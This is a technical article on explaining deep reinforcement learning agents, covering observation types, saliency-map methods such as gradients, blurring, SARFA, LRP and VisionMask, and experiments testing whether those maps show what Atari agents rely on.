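# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents with different kinds of observation

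## What does a deep reinforcement learning agent observe, and what can be explained about it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions or estimates how good they are. Such agents play video games, control robots and manage communication networks. People can't read the reasons for an agent's choices from the network's weights, so the field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain those choices. Some of its methods work only on images. Others work on any kind of input, but they need either small inputs or access to the agent's internal estimates.

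### The loop, the policy and the value estimates

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) trained agents on a version of the arcade game Frogger in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The player steers frogs across a road and then over a river, on floating logs, to lilypads at the top of the screen. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, picks one of four moves (north, south, east or west) and receives a reward: 5,000 for reaching a lilypad, −200 for a death, −300 for running out of lives and −1 for every step.

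The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a lilypad reward of 5,000 that is ten steps away adds about 4,522 to the return.

The policy, π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in state s. The state value, V(s), is the average return that follows from s if the agent keeps to its policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the average return if the agent first takes action a, whether or not the policy favours it, and keeps to the policy afterwards. As OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the subject, points out, the state value is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy:

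V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, V(s) is the largest Q(s,a). A trained network only estimates these quantities, and its estimates may be wrong.

Policy entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Sequeira and Gervasio divide it by its largest possible value, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) / ln N

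Here N is the number of actions. If the Frogger agent always moves north in some state, H is 0. If it makes all four moves equally often, H is 1. If it moves north with probability 0.7 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.1, H is about 0.68. A high H may mean that the agent has not learned which move is best, or that several moves are equally good.

### States and observations

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives, which may omit parts of the state. OpenAI warns that authors often write s, for state, where o, for observation, would be correct, because the agent usually has no access to the state. In a paper about video games, π(a|s) therefore tends to mean the probability of an action given the screens the network received.

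In Sequeira and Gervasio's game, the observations leave out the speed of the logs. If two situations differ only in that speed, the agent receives the same observation and has the same action probabilities in both. A person watching the full screen might explain a hesitant move by a fast log, but the log's speed cannot be the reason.

### Four kinds of observation

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the image observation that became a standard in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 games. They converted the 210×160 colour screen to grey, shrank it to 110×84, cropped an 84×84 region around the playing area and stacked the last four frames, giving 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. A single frame of Pong shows only where the ball is, but four in sequence also show where it is going. The stack is still an observation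 rather than the full state, because the emulator's internal memory stays hidden.

A simulated robot usually supplies a short list, or vector, of measurements. In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a one-legged machine that learns to hop forward, the observation has 11 numbers: the height of the torso, the angles of the torso and three joints, and six velocities. By default it omits the horizontal position, so the agent does not observe how far it has travelled. Vectors can be much longer, such as the 348 numbers that the two-legged figure in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* produces at each step.

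Symbolic features are even smaller, and a designer has already given them a meaning. Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agent receives four features, one for each compass direction. Each takes one of six values: empty, water, car, log, lilypad or bounds (the edge of the playing field), so there are at most 6⁴ = 1,296 different observations.

Text observations vary in length. In *TextWorld* (2018), which describes a learning environment built from text adventure games, the observation is the passage that the game prints after a command, and the agent never sees the underlying state directly. One such passage, quoted in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reads "You are in front of a garden". Descriptions in early text games were short, averaging 10.5 and 65.21 words in the two games used in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games Using Deep Reinforcement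 Learning* (2015). Agents built on large language models take in far more text, because they act on the history as well as the latest message. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formally defines each observation as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with its own length, and the policy conditions on the task prompt and all earlier outputs and observations. In practice, memory limits how much history an agent can use. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) kept only the ten most recent rounds for a TextWorld agent and held the training prompt under 1,280 tokens.

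These inputs differ in structure as well as size. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a method can blur a patch and the picture will still resemble the game. Neighbouring entries in Hopper's list may be an angle in radians and a speed in metres per second, so averaging them is meaningless. Deleting a word from a text shortens it and may reverse its meaning. Any method that estimates the effect of removing part of the input therefore needs a separate definition of "missing" for each kind of input.

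### Three targets of explanation

An explanation can show which parts of the input mattered for an action, which moments mattered in a stretch of behaviour, or what the policy does overall. The Frogger agent can illustrate all three, particularly when compared with a hypothetical counterpart that plays the same game from stacked 84×84 frames.

Suppose the frog is on the road with a car nearby to the east, and the agent moves north. An explanation of the input divides the credit for that move among features. The symbolic agent has four features, and most of the credit might go to "east = car". For the pixel agent, the usual explanation is a saliency map, an overlay on the frame that marks how much each region affects the output, and the patch around the car might light up. The best-performing of Sequeira and Gervasio's agents detects a car in its own lane at up to 60 pixels, and every car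 within that range produces the same value, so no explanation of its input can include the car's exact distance. The saliency map does show a location, but the viewer has to decide whether the patch mattered as a car, as a colour or as an obstacle in a certain lane.

Finding the moments that matter most requires a different calculation, such as ranking them by the gap between the best and worst action values. The gap may be large on the road with a car one move away, since one move ends in death and another reaches the next lane. It may be small on the grass at the start, where the next move may make little difference. This method uses only the network's outputs, so it works the same way for the symbolic agent and its pixel-based counterpart.

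Some facts about a policy appear only across many games. Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent with a penalty of −10,000 for dying in the river, twice the size of the lilypad reward. In 2,000 test games it never fell in, but it never got past the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 to the limit of 100 moves per level. Typically it crossed the road, reached the grass strip before the river, did not jump and eventually stepped back into traffic. Another agent, which could detect cars up to 140 pixels away in its own lane, lost 888 lives to cars and ran out of moves 3,027 times. The agent with the 60-pixel range lost 1,051 lives to cars but ran out of moves only 14 times. Excess caution held back the agent with the longer range, and this would be hard to see in a saliency map of one frame.

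Surveys of the field classify explanation methods differently. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate feature-level methods, which find the important parts of an observation, from state-level methods, which find the critical steps of a trajectory. They also have groups for methods that trace behaviour to training data and for policies that people can read directly. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, have no separate class for methods that pick out important moments, and they classify summaries made of selected moments as explanations of the whole policy. Saulières (2026), in a later survey with the same title, covers more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action.

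The disagreement over where moments belong reflects their two uses. Someone investigating a lost game wants the steps that decided it, while someone deciding whether to deploy the agent wants steps that represent its general behaviour. Steps from a freak accident are useful to the investigator but could badly mislead the person deciding on deployment.

### The claimed trade-off

Sequeira and Gervasio compare their framework with earlier work on Atari agents and describe the trade-off between the two families of methods. Zahavy and colleagues grouped game states with t-SNE, which lays out high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Greydanus and colleagues disturbed one region of the image at a time and measured how far the policy changed. Sequeira and Gervasio write that such methods scale to large inputs but "cannot generalize to tasks with non-image-based inputs". Their own method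 picks out noteworthy moments from statistics of the agent's experience, such as how often it met a situation and how certain its choice was, and they describe it as agnostic to the type of observation.

Sequeira and Gervasio's experiment tests little of this claim. All its agents had the four symbolic features and learned by standard Q-learning, which needs no neural network at that size. Part of the framework counts how often the agent visited each state. These counts are informative when at most 1,296 observations can occur and each one recurs often. A stack of 28,224 grey values seldom repeats exactly, so nearly every count would be one unless somebody first grouped similar images. The other half of the claim is also open to question. Sequeira and Gervasio themselves call the method of Greydanus and colleagues computationally demanding, because it sweeps the whole image at every step,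 and t-SNE accepts any list of numbers, whether or not they came from an image.

Part of the difficulty is that "general" can mean four things. One is that the calculation stays the same whatever form the observation takes. The gap between action values is general in this sense, but blurring a patch of pixels is not, because it requires an image.

Some explanation methods depend on the learning algorithm. Sequeira and Gervasio's framework uses estimates of action values (Q) and state values (V), which any value-based algorithm can provide. Proximal Policy Optimization, one of the most widely used algorithms according to Cheng and colleagues, learns the policy directly. It provides action probabilities, which are enough to compute the entropy, but an analyst who needs action values must estimate them separately. Other methods, such as disturbing an image and recording the change in output,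 work on any network that takes images, however it was trained. Saulières makes a similar distinction between model-specific methods, which rely on a certain type of policy, and model-agnostic ones, which treat the agent as a black box.

A method can also be general in the sense that it is practical to run on large inputs. The Shapley value, a feature's average added contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed, has the same definition for symbols and for pixels. Four features can be present or absent in 16 combinations, but 28,224 pixel values have 2 to the power of 28,224. Exact calculation by enumeration is then impossible, so analysts must approximate or merge pixels into groups. Sweeping over an 84×84 image one position at a time takes 7,056 evaluations of the network. This is easily done for one frame, but a game of 300 steps needs about 2.1 million evaluations.

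Lastly, a person has to be able to look at the result. Sequeira and Gervasio turn their selected moments into short video clips, provided the agent's behaviour "can be readily visualized". This does not depend on the form of the observation. Hopper's agent receives 11 numbers, but the simulator can draw the leg, so a viewer can watch it stumble. An agent that trades shares or routes network traffic may have the same kind of input but no physical scene to draw. The method can still find the moment, but the viewer sees only a row of numbers.

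## How do explanations for image-based agents work?

Most explanations of agents that act on images are saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) sorts the methods for making them into three groups. Some use gradients, some pass scores back through the network under modified rules, and some alter parts of the image and record the change in output. Other researchers build the map into the agent as an attention module, or train a separate network to generate it.

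### Gradients

The analyst picks one output of the network, f(x), such as the state value or the score of the chosen action, and computes its derivative with respect to every pixel:

∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the output changes as pixel i gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass from the output to the input. A map therefore requires one forward pass (running the network on the frame) and one backward pass.

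Gradient maps take little computation and have an exact meaning, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found them hard to interpret. Changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image the game could never show. For example, a faint speckle over the whole screen may raise the agent's output more than any movement of the ball.

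A derivative also describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose an output rises with the brightness of the ball until brightness reaches 0.5 and stays flat after that. At a brightness of 0.9 the derivative is zero, so the map leaves the ball dark, even though erasing the ball would reduce the output to zero. Methods such as guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT alter the backward pass to get cleaner maps. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) points out that all such methods need access to the agent's internals. These methods also fail on agents that are not fully differentiable, such as the chess engine Stockfish.

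### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small region of the image at a time because they wanted a change that a person could picture. Their agents received one 80×80 grey frame per step and used an LSTM, a network layer with a memory, to carry information from earlier frames. The agents learned with A3C, which trains a policy and a state value together, and one network produced both.

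To disturb frame I around pixel (i, j), the method makes a blurred copy of the whole frame, A(I), with a Gaussian blur whose standard deviation is 3 pixels. It then mixes the copy with the original:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a bell-shaped mask centred on (i, j), with a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 pixels). If the mask peaks at 1, the blurred copy supplies all of the centre pixel, about 61% of a pixel five pixels away, and about 14% of one ten pixels away. The blur therefore fades out without leaving an edge. A plain grey square would add an outline and a colour that the game never shows, and these might themselves change the output. Blurring the ball in Pong turns it into a smudge, which makes its exact position harder to recover.

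The network now runs on the disturbed frame, I′, while all earlier frames stay as they were. The score for that location is half the squared change in the policy output:

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

Here π_u is the list of logits, the raw numbers that the softmax function turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. A second score measures the effect on the state value:

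S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

The method is still related to gradients, because the change in output approximates the slope in one direction, from the real frame towards the blurred one. A gradient can point towards any image, and Greydanus and colleagues suggest that their maps are easier to interpret because the method is restricted to a local, visible change.

Scoring every pixel of an 80×80 frame takes 6,400 forward passes on disturbed frames, plus one on the original for comparison. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives a 16×16 grid and reduces the total to 257 passes, about one twenty-fifth of the work. Each pass outputs both the policy and the value, so making a second map takes almost no extra computation. For one of their 2,000-frame episodes, the total falls from about 12.8 million passes to 514,000.

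The program then enlarges the 16×16 grid to the size of the game screen and adds the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red. In Space Invaders, an alien first turned blue as the agent lined up a shot, and later red as the reward for hitting it came closer. A viewer of the plain video could not tell whether the agent was aiming at single aliens or spraying shots at dense groups.

When an agent receives a stack of four frames, like those of Mnih and colleagues, an explanation method must also choose which frames to blur. Blurring only the newest frame leaves the ball's three earlier positions visible, so the agent may still be able to work out where the ball is. Blurring the same region in all four frames removes more information, but the map then can't show whether the agent relies on the ball's position or its motion.

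Other perturbation methods alter the image in different ways. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of one colour across the image and records how much the chosen action's value falls. RISE multiplies the image by hundreds or thousands of random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. It then deletes different combinations of them, fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from the superpixels that remain, and uses that model's weights as the map.

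### Isolating the chosen action

The squared change in the logits covers all actions, including those the agent did not choose. Puri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess position in which Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move, so the queen looks important under a score based on the overall change. Removing a black pawn on c6 causes a different error. The value of Stockfish's move barely changes, but another bishop move becomes more attractive, which changes the policy and gives the pawn a high score.

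Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term for each error. The first is specificity. A softmax turns the action values into shares that add up to 1, and the chosen action â has the share

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The specificity is how much this share falls after the perturbation, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If every action value drops by the same amount, the shares don't change and Δp is zero.

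The second term is relevance. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes shares for the remaining actions and measures how far these shares move. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Relevance is K = 1/(1 + D), so it runs from 1 for no disturbance among the other actions down towards 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

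S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For example, suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, so the agent chooses the first. The table compares three possible perturbations and includes half the squared change in the action values, the formula Greydanus and colleagues apply to logits.

| Values after perturbation | Half the squared change | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 (all fall by 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
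| 1, 1, 0 (only the chosen action falls) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2, 1, 2 (only the third action rises) | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The squared change is smallest for the one perturbation that affects only the chosen action, and SARFA ranks that perturbation first. But the penalty in the last row is mild because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts. Here the smaller part is Δp, so relevance has to drop a long way before it lowers the score much. The softmax also makes the score depend on the scale of the rewards. If the three values were 20, 10 and 0, the chosen action's value could fall by 5 and its share would still be above 0.99.

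Puri and colleagues' paper is a better source for reimplementing SARFA than the benchmark by Huber and colleagues. The benchmark prints K as the divergence itself, so disturbing other actions would raise the saliency score, whereas it lowers the score in the original formula.

SARFA does not specify how to remove a feature. For Atari games, Puri and colleagues used the blur method from Greydanus and colleagues. For chess and Go, they removed one piece at a time, except when that would make the position illegal, as removing a king would. Puri and colleagues list three limitations. First, removal cannot show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square that a rook needs to cross. Second, some perturbed inputs could never occur in the game. Third, SARFA scores features one at a time, so it ignores any dependence between them.

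### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output for the chosen action among the neurons of the layer below. Each of those neurons passes its share further down, until the shares reach the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes this method for Atari networks, among others. LRP splits up the output that the network actually produced, whereas gradients measure how the output would respond to a small change.

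The rule for dividing relevance varies. Under the z⁺-rule, a neuron j with activation aⱼ receives relevance from each neuron k above it in proportion to its positive contribution, where wⱼₖ is the weight of the connection:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σₙ(aₙwₙₖ)⁺] Rₖ

The superscript plus sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and −1. The first input receives 6.67, the second 3.33 and the third nothing, so the total is still 10. Every layer preserves this total, so the brightness of the finished map reflects the size of the agent's original output.

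Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the z⁺-rule marks too much of the screen for a viewer to take in quickly. His argmax variant gives all the relevance to the largest contributor, so the first input in the example would receive the full 10. He applies it only between convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. He keeps the z⁺-rule for the fully connected layers near the output and for the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, because using argmax there too would leave only a few isolated dots.

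In the racing game Enduro, the z⁺-rule highlighted the cars ahead and the edge of the road, while the argmax variant highlighted only the cars that mattered for the move. An earlier gradient map had highlighted roughly the right area but did not distinguish individual cars. A simpler way to reduce what a map highlights is to show only the highest relevance values. Huber tried this with the top 42 values, which worked for Space Invaders but left out the player's position in Pac-Man.

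LRP needs a rule for every type of layer. Huber's agents used a dueling network, which estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately and then adds them. His rule for this addition splits the relevance of the chosen action between the two parts in proportion to their positive values. If the state value is 8 and the chosen action's advantage over the average is 2, they receive relevance of 8 and 2. The map shows the first part in red and the second in green, so a viewer can distinguish what made the situation good from what made the action better than its alternatives.

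The choice of rule may also depend on the kind of input. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a rule equivalent to z⁺ for its Atari agents because pixel values and the activations in those networks are never negative. For the first layer, it used the ω²-rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of pixel brightness. This matters for dark regions because a pixel with the value zero contributes nothing and would therefore receive no relevance under the z⁺-rule.

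### Attention built into the agent

An attention module is a part of the network that computes a weight for each location and multiplies the features there by that weight. Locations with weights near zero have little influence on later layers. The network already computes the weights whenever the agent acts, so displaying them as a map takes almost no extra work.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds an attention module to the part of a standard Atari network that extracts features from the image. The modified agents scored about as well as the originals. A second design gave more faithful saliency maps but slightly lower scores.

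Attention maps tend to be coarse because attention usually acts on a small grid of features rather than on pixels. On a 7×7 grid over an 84×84 frame, each weight corresponds to a block 12 pixels wide. Earlier filters also mix in pixels from outside that block, so a bright cell does not prove that the important object lies within it.

The larger drawback is that the module has to be trained together with the agent, so it can't explain an agent that was trained without it. An analyst could train a new agent with attention, but the attention maps would explain that agent, which may play differently from the original.

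### Training a separate mask generator

In a driving game, two cars may block the road when either one alone would stop the agent from accelerating. Blurring one car leaves the other in view, so the policy hardly changes and neither car receives a high score. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) criticise single-patch methods for missing such joint effects. Their alternative, VisionMask (Zuo and colleagues, IJCAI 2025), trains a second network to find a set of pixels that together reproduce the agent's choice.

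Training begins with a record of the agent's play. For Super Mario Bros, the training set contained 7,754 frames, each with the action that the agent took. The mask generator is DeepLabv3, a network originally designed to separate the objects in a photograph from their background. It receives a frame, s, and produces one mask mᵢ for each available action i, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Each mask then creates two altered frames:

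sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

s̃ᵢ = s ⊙ (1 − mᵢ) + r ⊙ mᵢ

The first frame keeps what the mask selects and fills the rest with a reference image, r. The second does the inverse, keeping only what the mask rejected. The trained agent, which stays fixed, processes both frames, and its outputs show how to adjust the generator.

Three penalties guide the training, one of which contrasts actions. The agent's chosen action should score highest when the agent receives the frame masked for that action, and low when it receives the frames masked for other actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the mask for "fire" might keep an approaching shark that the mask for "move up" leaves out.

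Another penalty in VisionMask applies to the inverse-masked frame, which contains only the pixels the mask leaves out. If the mask has captured everything the agent needs, these pixels should give the agent no reason to prefer any action. VisionMask therefore rewards high entropy on this frame, which pushes the action probabilities towards equality.

The last penalty is on the mask's area, because a mask that kept the whole frame would do well on the other two penalties. It compares the average mask value with a target, and a target of 0.1 gave the sparsest masks without making the other results much worse. Zuo and colleagues say they want no minimum size, since the mask for an unchosen action may need to be empty. However, their printed formula uses the absolute difference from the target, so it also penalises masks whose average falls below the target.

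VisionMask removes parts of a frame by replacing them with the matching parts of a reference image, which Zuo and colleagues chose separately for each game. They used the current frame's background colour for Super Mario Bros, a constant blue for Ms. Pac-Man, and a picture of the empty sea with the oxygen bar for Seaquest. For Super Mario Bros, they also tried black, the average colour and a blur. The agent chose the same action on the masked frame as on the original 97.8% of the time with the background colour and 94.4% of the time with the blur.

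### Cost and access

| Method | Work for one map | Access to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Weights of a differentiable network |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 257 forward passes at every fifth pixel, 6,401 at every pixel | Policy logits or state value for any chosen input |
| SARFA | The same sweep as the blur, or one query per removable piece in chess | Action values for any chosen input |
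| LRP | One forward pass and one backward sweep | Weights, activations and a rule for each layer type |
| Built-in attention | The agent's normal forward pass | Control over the agent's design and training |
| VisionMask | One pass of the mask generator, after training | Gradients through the agent during training, then only its input and action |

Huber and colleagues timed several perturbation methods on a single Nvidia GTX Titan X graphics card. In their version of the blur method, the radius of the blurred circle also sets the spacing between samples. A map took 22.84 seconds at a radius of 1, 5.79 seconds at 2 and 2.62 seconds at 3. Explaining 1,000 frames would therefore take more than six hours at a radius of 1 and about 44 minutes at a radius of 3. SARFA with the same blur took 23.70 seconds at a radius of 1, so its more elaborate score adds little time. Replacing the blur with black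 circles cut this to 12.05 seconds, so blurring took about half of the time.

VisionMask does most of its computation during training. Super Mario Bros has seven actions in this setting, so each training frame produces 14 altered frames for the agent to process. Ten rounds through the training set took Zuo and colleagues about 41 minutes and required roughly 1.09 million agent evaluations. The blur method could explain about 4,200 frames, or two long episodes, with the same number of evaluations. This comparison slightly understates VisionMask's computation because it leaves out the backward passes and the generator's own computation. VisionMask needs less computation than the blur method for many hours of play, but more for a few frames. An analyst comparing several agents needs a new generator for each one.

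"Model-agnostic" has a narrower meaning for VisionMask than for SARFA. Zuo and colleagues call VisionMask model-agnostic because it works with any vision-based agent and, after training, needs only the agent's input and action. But training VisionMask requires sending gradients back through the agent, so it can't be used with Stockfish or with an agent available only through a remote service. SARFA and the blur method work in both cases, as long as the service accepts altered inputs and returns action values or logits.

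### Which steps need an image

The removal rule is the step that most obviously depends on having an image, since blurring requires neighbouring pixels and filling with a background colour requires a background. Greydanus and colleagues could not blur the agent's memory, a vector of 256 numbers with no spatial order, so to measure its importance they shrank the whole vector by 1%. They still scored importance by how far the policy moved. Puri and colleagues took a similar approach in chess, where they removed pieces instead of blurring.

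Several shortcuts assume that neighbouring pixels have similar importance. They include scoring every fifth pixel and interpolating the rest, grouping pixels into superpixels, and enlarging a coarse attention grid. For Hopper, a one-legged robot whose observation has 11 numbers, skipping four entries out of five would leave most measurements without a score. But there is no need to skip any, because changing each number once takes only 12 forward passes, including one for comparison. Even the Humanoid robot, whose observation has 348 numbers, needs only 349 passes, not many more than one sampled Atari map.

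Other steps depend on the design of the network. Huber's argmax rule applies only between convolutional layers, so for an agent without such layers, his method is just the ordinary z⁺-rule. VisionMask's generator is an image network, so an agent with another kind of observation would need a different generator. Attention can assign weights to any list of parts, such as words or sensors, but the module in Nikulin and colleagues' agents works on image features.

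The overlay is the last step that depends on the observation being an image, and it affects every family. The viewer has to interpret each bright region, as with the patch around the car in Frogger. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, concluded from tests on Atari games that the maps are better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to explaining behaviour. Scores for a vector can be shown in a bar chart, but the viewer then needs to know what each entry stands for.

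The core calculations do not require an image. Derivatives, the squared change in output, SARFA's two terms, the z⁺-rule and VisionMask's penalties all work with a vector. Zuo and colleagues say that their technique could extend to other kinds of features, although all six of their test environments supply images. However, a derivative per radian cannot be compared with a derivative per metre per second until the two measurements are on a common scale. SARFA and VisionMask also assume a short list of separate actions, because they compare the chosen action with the rest. Hopper's agent sets a turning force at each of three joints, and each force can take any value within a range, so neither method would apply directly even with a suitable removal rule.

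## Do saliency maps show what an agent relies on?

An agent relies on a feature if it would behave differently without that feature. A saliency map is a guess about which features the agent relies on, and it is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a trained network uses. Researchers therefore test maps by planting a cue that they know the agent uses, by changing the game itself, or by giving the network altered frames and comparing its outputs with the map.

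### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues built agents that could cheat. They marked a strong "expert" agent's most probable action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. An agent could therefore do well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels held random values. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell cheats from controls by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the two groups in all three games tested.

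The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one cheating agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After the plain videos, 48.4% said the cheating agent had the more robust strategy and 35.5% chose the control agent. After the videos with maps, 25.8% chose the cheating agent and 58.1% the control agent. The share who could not tell was 16.1% both times. The students were also asked what each agent mainly looked at. For the cheating agent, 67.7% named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same percentage named the hint pixels afterwards.

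This evidence is encouraging but limited. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for part of the improvement. At the end, 13 of the 31 still did not pick the control agent. The hint was also an easy case, because it appeared apart from the game and was enough to determine the right action.

Most saliency maps can't be checked against a planted answer. In Pong, for example, Greydanus and colleagues saw that the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. This may be true, but they did not test it by making the opponent less predictable.

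### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues found that such inferences usually went untested. Of the 90 papers they searched, 11 used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

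Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the state of the game, and the game draws the new frame. Blurring changes the pixels but not the game state. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. They trained agents with A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a state value together, and tested three claims based on gradient, blur and object-based maps. The experiments supported none of them.

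The best-known claim is that strong Breakout agents aim at the tunnel they open through the bricks, which lets the ball bounce around behind the wall. Saliency maps suggest this because they often highlight the tunnel. If the claim is right, they should also highlight a tunnel in another place. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original saliency. The agent may still have learned something about a tunnel in one particular place, but the general claim that it aims at tunnels failed this test.

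In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the interventions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274.

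This result counts only partly against the maps. Changing the score affected play, so the maps correctly marked it as an influence on the agent. But the brightness of the score did not show what the agent used it for, or how badly the agent would play when the score was wrong.

The last claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient in the videos as they approached. Measurements did not show this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between saliency and distance were weak and differed in sign from one enemy to another. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was statistically significant.

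Huber and colleagues point out that when a hypothesis fails in these tests, the map may have misrepresented the network, or it may have been accurate and the person may have read too much into it. Telling these two cases apart requires a test in which nobody interprets the map.

### Randomised networks and revealed pixels

Huber and colleagues ran two such tests on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 states from each game. All four agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each possible move.

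The first test, known as a sanity check, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Most of the methods passed, but the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did not. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, although this layer most directly affects the agent's decision.

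Blurring was not the cause, since black circles gave much the same result. The fault lay in the score, which adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a disturbed patch changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and the output layer multiplies that change by a matrix of weights, W. The score is then ½‖WΔh‖². If W contains independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected score for N actions is

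½Nσ²‖Δh‖²

Apart from a constant, this depends only on how much the patch changed the hidden layer. A region where the patch changes the hidden layer a lot therefore tends to stay bright, whatever the output layer has learned. Huber and colleagues fixed the method by measuring only the value of the action being explained, which made the maps depend much more strongly on the output layer. This was the first computational evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection to a score that covers all the actions.

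LIME, which scores superpixels, also looked suspicious on one of the three similarity measures. That measure compares edges, and every LIME map of a frame has the same superpixel edges, so the result is probably weak evidence about the network.

A sanity check can expose a bad method but cannot show that a map is correct, so the second test measures fidelity. Researchers commonly measure it by deleting pixels in order of saliency and recording how quickly the output falls. Huber and colleagues rejected deletion because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. They started with a fully altered frame and revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the most salient. If the map is faithful, the output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

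Huber and colleagues ran the test with two fills, black and random noise, and measured two outputs for the chosen action. One was its full value, Q(s,a), which largely reflects how good the situation is. The other was its advantage, which is the amount by which Q(s,a) exceeds the average over all actions and reflects the choice between moves. The table gives the mean areas they report for Pac-Man. Larger areas are better.

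| Map | Full value, black fill | Full value, noise fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
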